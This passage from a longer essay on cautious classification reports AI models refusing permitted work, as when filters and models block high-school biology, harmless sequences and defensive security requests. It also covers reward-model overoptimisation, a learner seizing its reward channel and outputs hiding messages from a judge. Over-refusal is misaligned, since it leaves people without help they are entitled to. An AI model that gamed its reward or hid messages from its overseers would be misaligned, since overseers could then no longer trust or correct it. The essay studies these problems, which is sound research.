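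Rava and Gang therefore add Chow's third option. Their classifier uses two thresholds, leaves the cases in between undecided, and limits both error rates among the cases it decides. With the burrito scores above, limiting both rates to 5 per cent leaves 43 per cent of burritos undecided, and limiting both to 1 per cent leaves 81 per cent. Rava and Gang set the thresholds with labelled examples not used to train the score. Both limits then hold with whatever probability the user chooses, even if the score is poor, but a poor score leaves more cases undecided.

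Their guarantee holds if the proportions of good and bad cases change, but not if the distribution within either class changes. A new poison changes what bad burritos are like, so the guarantee no longer applies. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) gives error bounds for when both classes change, but the learner needs examples from the new distribution as well as the old one, and trainers have no examples of a poison they haven't thought of.

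### Rare harms and false alarms

Error rates within each class say little about how many of a filter's alarms are false. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | 5,000 |
| Allowed | 1 | 994,900 |

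About 98 per cent of the blocked requests are harmless, so whether the filter is worth having depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a wrong block does 1 unit of harm and a missed harmful request does 100, the filter prevents 9,900 units and causes 5,000, so it is worth having. If only one request in 100,000 were harmful, it would prevent 990 units and still cause 5,000, and users would be better off without it. The filter breaks even when about one request in 20,000 is harmful.

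The base rate also affects what a classifier's probabilities mean. Developers often train on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, because harmful ones are so rare in ordinary use. Elkan gives the correction for this. In terms of odds, if a share b of the training examples is harmful and a share b′ of real requests is, then

new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)].

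Suppose a classifier trained on a balanced set rates a request as 99 per cent likely to be harmful, or odds of 99 to 1. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful, the odds become 99 to 9,999, a probability of just under 1 per cent. Under the cost-based rule, the filter should let this request through, but only just.

The correction works only if harmful requests in deployment resemble the harmful ones in training, and harmless requests resemble the harmless ones in training. Rava and Gang's guarantee depends on the same condition.

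### A heavy penalty on false positives

If the right response to unequal costs is a higher threshold, it may seem that a conservative concept needs nothing more. A commenter on Arbital took this view of Yudkowsky's article. On this reading, the article roughly describes a classifier that minimises

(1 − λ)(100 × false positive rate + false negative rate) + λ × complexity,

where λ sets how much simplicity counts. The last term, which machine learning researchers call a regulariser, keeps the concept simple, and the factor of 100 is supposed to keep it narrow.

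The number game shows why this fails. All four rules fit all seven answers, so both error rates are zero for each rule. The rules then differ only in the complexity term, which is lowest for "all odd numbers", so that rule is chosen. Raising the penalty from 100 to a million changes nothing, because it multiplies an error rate of zero.

The penalty matters only when a training example contradicts the simple rule. It can make the burrito learner give a lot of weight to a poisoned burrito in the training data, but it has no effect on poisons that never appear there.

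The formula would express the right goal if its false positive rate covered everything the system will ever classify, but a learner can measure the rate only on its training examples. If those examples are ambiguous in ways that nobody has noticed, as Yudkowsky feared, the system doesn't have the information to work out what its trainers meant. He answered that the system has to stay very close to the positive examples. The commenter had allowed for this possibility, writing that if conservative concepts are different at all, the difference should come from detecting ambiguity.

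False positives are usually penalised by giving each negative example more weight in training. Elkan proved that counting every negative example 100 times should move a learner's threshold from 0.5 to 0.990. But he also argued that reweighting has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce, and recommended training on the data as they are and applying the threshold afterwards. Practical experience with neural networks largely supports his argument.

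Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested the effect of weighting errors on one class more heavily in networks that can fit their training data perfectly. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 photographs, with class weights from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many pictures the networks called dogs, but this effect had mostly gone after 1,000 passes through the data. On an average test picture, 82 per cent of the differently weighted networks gave the same label. Networks with identical class weights but different random starting points agreed about as often, at 78 per cent.

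L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect of weighting the examples, because it stops the network from fitting them ever more confidently. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton found the L2 result useful but awkward, because the influence of the example weights then depends on the strength of a penalty unrelated to the cost of errors.

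Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with similar results. A small neural network that could separate two interlocking crescents of points ended up with the same boundary whatever the weights were. When a straight-line classifier was trained on the same task, which no straight line can do perfectly, the weights kept their effect to the end of training, because the classifier had to make some errors and the weights determined which ones.

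The zero-error argument strictly applies only to counts of errors, whereas networks minimise a smooth loss that approaches zero without reaching it. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why the weights still lose their effect. With the usual loss, a linear classifier that can separate the data converges to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on both sides. Giving an example a weight of 100 is the same as including it 100 times, and the extra copies don't move the boundary because they are all in the same place.

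They also found that a different loss fixes this. The usual loss shrinks exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident about an example. If the loss shrinks more slowly, as a power of the confidence, the weights keep their influence even when the classifier gets every training example right. In tests on photographs with unbalanced training data, the slower-shrinking loss raised accuracy by up to 9 percentage points over the usual loss with the same kind of weighting.

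So a heavy penalty can move a boundary that already fits all the data, but that alone does not make the concept conservative. The remedy pushes the boundary away from the negative examples and towards the positive ones, but a linear classifier still accepts an unlimited region on one side of a plane. The robot would be stricter about things that resemble the five non-burritos in its training set, but would still accept a poisoned burrito that resembles none of them.

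The error penalties do produce a narrow concept if the learner keeps all the rules that fit and applies the threshold to their combined probability, instead of choosing one rule first. In the number game on the range from 1 to 100, the two-part score gave new odd numbers probabilities from 82.3 per cent, for numbers such as 99, to 99.5 per cent, for 7, 11 and 17. If a correct acceptance is worth 1, the learner accepts the following.

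| Cost of a wrong acceptance | Threshold | New numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.800 | all odd numbers |
| 10 | 0.909 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 7, 11, 17 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | none |

As the penalty for wrongly including a number rises, the learner's concept matches each of Yudkowsky's four rules in turn, from "all odd numbers" down to the bare list. If the learner could also ask about a number for a penalty of 0.2, then with a penalty of 100 for wrong inclusion it would ask about every new odd number, since even a probability of 99.5 per cent is below the 99.8 per cent needed to include one without asking. This improves greatly on the commenter's idea because the penalty now applies to errors the learner might make on new cases, not only to those it made in training. But it relies entirely on the learner's probabilities.

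### Probabilities on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 90 per cent of the cases it rates at 90 per cent are positive. An ordinary classifier with a threshold of 0.5 doesn't have to be calibrated, because it only has to put most cases on the correct side of the threshold. A cautious threshold is close to 1, where small errors in the probabilities can do a lot of harm. If only 95 per cent of the burritos that the robot rates at 99 per cent are good, serving them loses an average of 4.05 units per burrito instead of roughly breaking even.

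Probabilities this close to 1 are also hard to check. To be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 1 per cent, testers need about 300 cases in a row without an error. For the 0.2 per cent limit that applies when referral is possible, they need about 1,500.

Setting a good threshold does not always require correct probabilities. Elkan noted that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and common type, tend to give probabilities that are far too extreme but still rank cases in roughly the right order. He suggested finding the best threshold for them by experiment. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method also needs only a good ranking, because it uses a labelled sample to measure how often the network is wrong at each level of confidence. A threshold found this way is right for cases like those in the sample but may be wrong for others.

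Classifiers that guard language models constantly receive other cases. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine open models that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. They measured the *expected calibration error*, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers. They consider anything above 10 per cent poor. The lowest average error for any model was 14.4 per cent on prompts and 11.4 per cent on responses. Several models gave most of their answers with over 90 per cent confidence.

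The calibration errors behind these averages varied widely between datasets. For Llama-Guard, the error on prompts was 9.0 per cent on one dataset and 68.1 per cent on another. On prompts that attackers had altered to get past a model's safeguards, the WildGuard model had a calibration error of 34.9 per cent, even though it scored 92.8 per cent on F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A filter can therefore sort unfamiliar inputs well at its default threshold and still give probabilities that are too inaccurate for setting a more cautious one.

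These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer methods do better. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates the risk of a harmful response before the response is complete, using the probabilities the monitored model assigns to its possible outputs. It was better calibrated than earlier methods on nearly all the datasets and language models in the comparison.

A model that is well calibrated on one kind of input may not be on another. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier findings that calibration gets worse when the inputs change, even when accuracy partly holds up, though larger models trained on more data tend to do better on both. *CALIBER* (2026) trained language models to report their confidence before and after reasoning about mathematics problems, then tested them on science and trivia questions. Calibration on these improved consistently, but gaps between confidence and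 accuracy remained. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on easy school science questions and tested it on harder ones and on other question sets. It also tested image classifiers on increasingly distorted pictures, where its method had a lower calibration error than most others at every level of distortion.

In all these tests, the researchers chose the unfamiliar inputs and knew the right answers, so they could measure the gap. The inputs were exam questions and distorted photographs, not objects a system had found by searching for the highest score. The tests therefore give some reason to expect that better training will keep probabilities usable on moderately new cases, but much less reason to trust a figure of 99.8 per cent for a burrito unlike any before it.

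For a new kind of instance, nobody has past cases to check the probability against. In the number game, the probability for 99 was 82.3 per cent under strong sampling and 99.98 per cent under weak sampling. A learner that assumes weak sampling will accept 99 unless a wrong acceptance does about 4,800 times as much harm as a correct one does good. It can't tell from the seven answers which assumption is right.

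## What searching for the best instance does to a small error rate

Calibration tests and error limits describe the cases a system receives. A system that makes things also chooses among the instances its classifier accepts, and that choice can make an error almost certain even when the classifier's error rate is tiny.

Suppose the robot can consider a billion possible burritos, nearly all of them bad. Its classifier accepts 11,000, of which 10,000 are good and 1,000 are bad. It accepts only about one bad burrito in a million, so it would look excellent in almost any test. If the robot makes an accepted burrito at random, the chance that it is bad is 1,000/11,000, or about 9 per cent. But suppose the bad ones are cheaper, perhaps because their ingredients aren't refrigerated. If the robot makes the cheapest burrito its classifier accepts, that burrito will always be bad.

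The error rate is the same in both cases, but the errors relate differently to what the search favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the harmless extreme, in which every instance's score is too high by the same amount, so the search still picks the same instance. If price were unrelated to safety, the cheapest accepted burrito would be bad 9 per cent of the time, like a random one. But often the same omission causes both the error and the low price, as with the tiny screwdrivers.

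A search can do damage without covering all billion candidates. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives formulas for a system that draws N random candidates and returns any one that its classifier accepts. A larger N makes the system more likely to find an accepted candidate, but the chance that its choice is bad stays at 9 per cent. If the system instead returns the cheapest accepted candidate, and the bad ones are cheaper, its choice is bad whenever the draw includes a wrongly accepted burrito, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^N.

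| Candidates drawn | Chance of finding an accepted one | Chance that the cheapest accepted one is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 67% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

### Stronger searches need narrower boundaries

If a search covers N bad candidates and prefers any bad one to every good one, designers must keep the false positive rate to about 0.01/N to hold the risk of selecting a bad one at 1 per cent. In the earlier discussion of thresholds, bad burritos have an average test score of 0 and good ones an average of 2, with a standard deviation of 1.

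| Bad candidates in the search | Highest safe false positive rate | Good burritos still accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 37% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.3% |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.015% |

The robot will still find something to make, because a wider search also turns up more good burritos. If it turns up a million good ones, about 150 pass. But the robot loses nearly all the variety that made a wide search worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that the scores follow a normal curve far beyond anything the designers have observed. To check directly that the error rate is below one in 100 million, the designers would need to see the classifier reject about 300 million bad burritos in a row.

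When a learned concept is used to prohibit harm, a single missed harm is enough for the search to end in a harmful plan. Suppose a filter misses 1 per cent of harmful plans, and a system tries its plans in order of preference until one passes. If the first 100 plans are all harmful and the filter's misses are independent, the chance that a harmful plan gets through is 63 per cent. With 460 such plans it is 99 per cent. To reduce the risk for 460 plans to 1 per cent, the filter could miss only about one harmful plan in 46,000, and a filter that strict would also block many more harmless plans.

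### Loopholes in a conservative concept

A conservative boundary leaves fewer bad instances for a search to find, but Yudkowsky warned on Arbital that even a fairly simple and conservative concept might contain some dangerous instances, and that enough optimisation pressure could find them. He thought the central idea of conservatism might be simple enough to have no loopholes. But designers who relied on it to restrain a powerful system would need to be sure of that.

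One of his suggestions was to widen what counts as unusual. The system would treat an accepted instance as exceptional, and therefore not conservative, if it was the only accepted instance with the property the system was searching for. Suppose the robot is searching for a burrito that keeps for ten years, and exactly one accepted design does. The rule would exclude that design, which probably contains something ordinary burritos don't, such as a huge dose of preservative.

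Yudkowsky saw a reflective problem with this rule. Any event the system plans is special, at least because the system planned it, so a rule that counted every property might exclude everything. Even among 10,000 good burritos, one is special for being the cheapest. The rule can also miss real loopholes. In the billion-candidate example, 1,000 bad burritos share the low price, so that price doesn't make any one of them exceptional.

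Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculated how much information designers would have to supply to leave no loopholes. In their model, the designers fix an objective that scores outcomes, and a highly capable agent then brings about the best-scoring outcome it can reach. The designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be within reach. If each is reachable with probability p, the objective has to put a safe outcome at the top in roughly 1/p different situations. The number of bits it must contain about what the designers want is therefore at least

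D/p,

where D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. If D is 50 bits and p is one in a billion, the designers have to supply 50 billion bits. Random behaviour is safe in this model, because an agent that knows nothing about its environment is very unlikely to stumble on a catastrophe.

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one does not help predict the others. An extension allows groups of outcomes with equal value, but the groups must still be independent. This assumption excludes a short rule such as "nothing poisonous", which would settle billions of cases at once, so how far the result applies to burritos depends on whether safety has a short description.

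Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designers supply, some objective of that size does better than no optimisation, provided the agent optimises it by the right, limited amount. The designers might limit the search with a KL budget, or with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best candidates instead of taking the top one.

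### Training against a judge

A search against a fixed concept exploits the concept's mistakes, and nothing corrects them. Christiano's proposal to let a real judge determine the reward has an advantage here, because a learner that produces a bad burrito loses reward if the judge notices. Training therefore discourages that mistake and encourages the learner to find the concept "definitely a burrito" on its own.

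The argument depends on how much stronger the judge has to be than the learner. Christiano agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build, and he wasn't certain that the modest advantage he expected would be enough. He wanted to help the judge by having it assess the steps of a plan before the system took them, and by having it examine the learner's computation and training.

Yudkowsky doubted that such a judge could be secure because, apart from the problem of unknown poisons, the learner might seize control of its reward channel. He also suggested that generalising cautiously from sample burritos might be much simpler than defining an ideal judge, which would have to cover every poison that people could detect with enough computing power.

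A judge smarter than the learner may not be enough either, as Arbital's *Informed oversight* shows with a Sudoku puzzle. A weak system solves the puzzle and hands over part of its solution. The smarter judge can find its own solutions, but if most of them don't match the part it received, it can't tell whether that part belongs to a full solution. In another example, the judge has to reward cat pictures that contain no hidden message, but can't tell which pictures contain one.

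A commenter pointed out that the Sudoku system could show its full solution. A hidden message is harder to deal with, because revealing it proves that a picture is bad, but no short proof shows that a picture is good. Similarly, showing that a burrito is safe requires ruling out every toxin, even though finding one is enough to reject it. Christiano said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

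### Measurements on learned judges

Developers of language models routinely search against a *reward model*, which is trained on comparisons between responses to predict which ones people prefer. In *best-of-n sampling*, a system generates n responses and returns the one the reward model scores highest. The reward model usually stays fixed, so these experiments show what happens when its new mistakes aren't corrected.

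Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the standard measurements. Human labels were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, and the researchers then optimised against those. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed

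R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with n. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000.

According to the formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If quality peaked at the best of 100 responses, it would return to its starting level at about the best of 5 million. That is far beyond the tested range, but it shows how slowly best-of-n loses its gains as n increases.

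Larger reward models and more data improved the results. Independent, normally distributed errors would make the gains smaller than predicted but could not make quality fall, so the researchers attributed the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

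Asking the judge again helps, but with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds an amount proportional to ln k to the final score. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that evaluators that reason better are not necessarily harder to exploit, so a more capable judge may not be enough by itself.

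More recent measurements include some steep declines. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a legal reasoning model early in its training.

| Training step | Reward score | Accuracy on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

These accuracies come from only 84 cases. On a larger set of 320, the trained model was 43 percentage points less accurate than the original. It got 141 cases wrong that the original had got right, and corrected only 4 of the original's mistakes. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

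How far a search can usefully go depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tried best-of-n up to 8,192. The highest true reward they reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They also proved, for normally distributed true rewards, that the gain from any search is at most

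σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, searching harder can't raise this limit and risks making the result worse. For best-of-n, this means that a useful n grows roughly in proportion to M. The gains grow much more slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit by only 37 per cent.

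However, a wider search doesn't always lower quality. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains why by treating each score as true quality plus an error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a very high score still indicates high quality, and widening the search keeps helping. If extreme errors are more common than that, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and the chosen response becomes no better than a random one as the search widens. If the errors are largest for the worst responses, the chosen response can become worse than a random one.

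They then tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses was at least as good as the average response. All six exceptions were in writing code. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, accuracy fell from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points.

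In these tests, an ordinary measure of each reward model's overall ranking accuracy was almost as good as a measure of its highest scores at predicting where limiting n would help. Average performance is therefore a useful warning sign, at least for searches this small. But Gui and colleagues proved that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores hardly shows until n approaches 1/δ. A search among 32 responses has about a 0.3 per cent chance of encountering a flaw in the top ten-thousandth of scores, compared with 63 per cent for a search among 10,000.

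## What cautious prohibition classifiers cost in practice

A filter that has to withstand a determined search for its mistakes must be strict, and a strict filter also blocks harmless requests. Developers of language models have begun to measure how many harmless requests they block. They enforce some prohibitions with separate classifiers that read a conversation and can stop it, and others by training the model itself to refuse.

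### Refusals on ordinary traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with weapons of mass destruction. One classifier checks the user's messages and another checks the model's replies. Both are trained on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For instance, the list permits high-school chemistry but forbids purifying restricted chemicals.

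The researchers tuned their prototype to catch as much as possible, and it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They then greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and made the training data more varied. The improved filters covered the same dangers but refused only about 1.74 per cent.

The improved filters also stopped more attacks than the prototype, whereas raising the threshold alone would have let more harmful requests through. On a sample of prompts from people trying to extract forbidden answers, the model's own trained refusals failed 14 per cent of the time, the prototype 0.5 per cent, and the improved filters less than that. But those people had been attacking the prototype, so the comparison probably overstates the improvement.

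For a version limited to chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms below fixed limits. On longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, false alarms could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. This resembles Neyman-Pearson classification, but the designers limited the less dangerous error, and that limit determined the share of missed attacks.

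They then tested this version on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, where it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It blocked 95 per cent of a separate set of attacks, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. They estimated that the filters added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model, based on the cost of processing each token in a sample of real traffic.

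In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the computing power the filters need. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, screens every exchange and refers suspicious ones to a larger classifier rather than to a person. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the probe can be oversensitive because its alarms lead to a second check instead of a refusal. The probe referred about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the system refused 0.05 per cent of traffic, or about one in 110 of the referred exchanges.

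The 0.05 per cent figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The system ran in "shadow" mode, classifying the traffic without acting on it. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs.

| Design | Production traffic refused | Added computing, relative to the oldest | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100% | 19 |
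| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150% | 9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 28% | 9 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 0.050% | 3.5% | 5 |

In the table, refusals fall by about a third. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent drop because it compares the 0.05 per cent refusal rate with the 0.38 percentage points measured earlier on a different sample. The final design refuses 14 more queries per 100,000 than the one before it, but it needs far less computing and may be harder to break.

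The evidence for the last advantage is thin. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final design, and 13 in 695,000 on the oldest. If the final design were as weak as the oldest, testers would have found about four serious weaknesses in it on average, with roughly a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none.

### A margin set wide on purpose

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used much broader filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05 per cent above, because a session can contain many queries. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users got a weaker answer instead of none.

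Making false alarms less harmful justifies a wider filter. If sending a harmless request to another model is only a fifth as bad as refusing it, the blocking threshold in the earlier poison example falls from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the extra width a "safety margin". The company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Later in June, it tightened the cybersecurity filter after researchers at Amazon reported a way around it. The new version blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

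Outside testers saw the effects mostly in science. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had about 8 per cent of its tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. Another firm, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. In a small self-published test, seconds0 put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to both models. Opus 4.8 answered them all, but the filter on Fable 5 blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology. It blocked none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

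seconds0 called this a misfire, but a filter that reacts to the subject was close to what Anthropic intended. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts, describing harmless uses in detail, and retrained it. The new filter diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology requests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. The company checked that the new filter still generally triggers on harmful and *dual-use* requests (those that could serve either medicine or weapons). It did not publish how often the filter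 misses harmful requests, so the only known improvement is that it diverts fewer harmless ones.

The filters on Claude Opus 5 changed in a similar way. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports Anthropic's claim that they trigger 85 per cent less often, and a fall from 42 to 5 per cent on the FrontierBench benchmark. But gains in what models can do can offset progress on false alarms. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that it kept a wider margin because the model was better at cyberattacks. Fable 5.1 produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but its filters are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

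### Harmless requests that look harmful

Few ordinary requests come close to the boundary of a prohibition, so researchers who test for *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, write or collect harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, an early test set, pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. OR-Bench is a larger collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

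*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. A simplicity prior favours a rule based on the word "kill" over one based on the programmer's intent, unless the training data include harmless uses of the word. The prohibition then becomes too wide even though no one chose a cautious threshold. Strengthening safety training so that a model refuses more harmful prompts may also make it refuse more harmless prompts that resemble them.

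Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found many refusals of harmless requests in an audit of 21 open-weight models. Llama-3-8B declined to help a user with a website for debatable content that focused on freedom of speech. A rule meant to protect a group can also make it harder to talk about that group. The same model declined to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. A later version, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12 per cent of those that mentioned Latinos.

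The audit measured both errors. On OR-Bench, five of the models had these rates:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the refusal rate and the rate of unsafe answers was practically zero (−0.03). A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe. Still, if developers make a model stricter without improving its judgement, it will refuse more harmless requests. Comparing different models hides this effect because their judgement also differs. Qwen, for example, did better than Airavata on both errors. The models are fairly old, and the rates of unsafe answers, unlike the refusal rates, varied considerably with the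 language model that judged them.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models refused very few prompts in XSTest and two similar early test sets, OKTest and CoCoNot, which were close to saturated. On the newer FalseReject, refusal rates still ranged from 15.2 to 45.2 per cent.

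On the hardest part of OR-Bench, Anthropic's filter blocked 17.4 per cent of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2 per cent. The filter therefore accounted for almost three-quarters of the refusals, though it makes little difference to a user which of the two caused them. Anthropic's system card describes Opus 5 as having among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. That can be consistent with the OR-Bench result, because the prompts differ and a strict filter can surround a model that rarely refuses.

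Trained refusals can show the trade-off directly. Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, its programming tool, and found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

### Scientists and defenders

A low average refusal rate across all traffic can hide a heavy burden on a few people. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on ordinary conversations. The filters wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and 26 per cent of graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA. Cunningham and colleagues saw the same pattern when they set their probe to flag the same small share of everyday conversations as a separate classifier. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier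 did.

Caution can also hinder people who are trying to prevent harm. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how well language models screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 82.8 per cent of the toxins and 37.6 per cent of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 76.4 and 6.6 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. The difference between Sonnet and Opus on toxins could be due to chance, but Sonnet declined nearly six times as many harmless sequences, so much of its extra caution seems to have brought little or no benefit. Even declining a real toxin is a poor result for this task because, as *BioFirewall* points out, it doesn't show that the model recognised the danger.

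Computer security has the same problem, since defenders must find a weakness before they can repair it. A security expert quoted on Simon Willison's weblog (2026) argued that developers could not remove a model's ability to answer such defensive requests without making it worse at fixing bugs and checking repairs. If a filter stops a defender from finding a bug, attackers with other tools can still exploit that bug, so a false positive can itself do harm. A threshold set by weighing the harm from each kind of error will be too strict if it counts false positives as mere inconvenience.

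### Partial answers

A system that must either answer in full or refuse has to make one decision about the whole request, even if only part of it is dangerous. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI removed this restriction in GPT-5. Its earlier model o3, which had learned to judge the user's intent, answered one request about igniting fireworks in full but refused another that asked for the same information. GPT-5's training focuses on the safety of the answer instead. A *safe completion* gives as much help as the safety rules allow, which may be a general explanation without the operational details.

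During reinforcement learning, each response earns a reward of

r = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness but only 0.2 for safety, a general overview scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. The rewards are 0.18, 0.6 and 0.1, so training favours the overview. The formula also counts "indirect" helpfulness, such as suggesting a safer alternative. It still permits some exchange of safety for helpfulness, however. If the detailed answer scored 0.7 for safety, it would earn 0.63 and beat the overview.

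To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. People then compared the models' answers to prompts from ChatGPT traffic about illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Judged safe | Judged the more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

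The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. o3 and GPT-5 differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the first two rows are better evidence.

On 620 prompts related to biological risks, including some harmless ones that resembled dangerous requests, the two experimental models were equally safe, and the one with safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. An automated grader rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers on these prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. Safe completions did slightly worse in one case, malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though the researchers think the additional failures were probably less severe.

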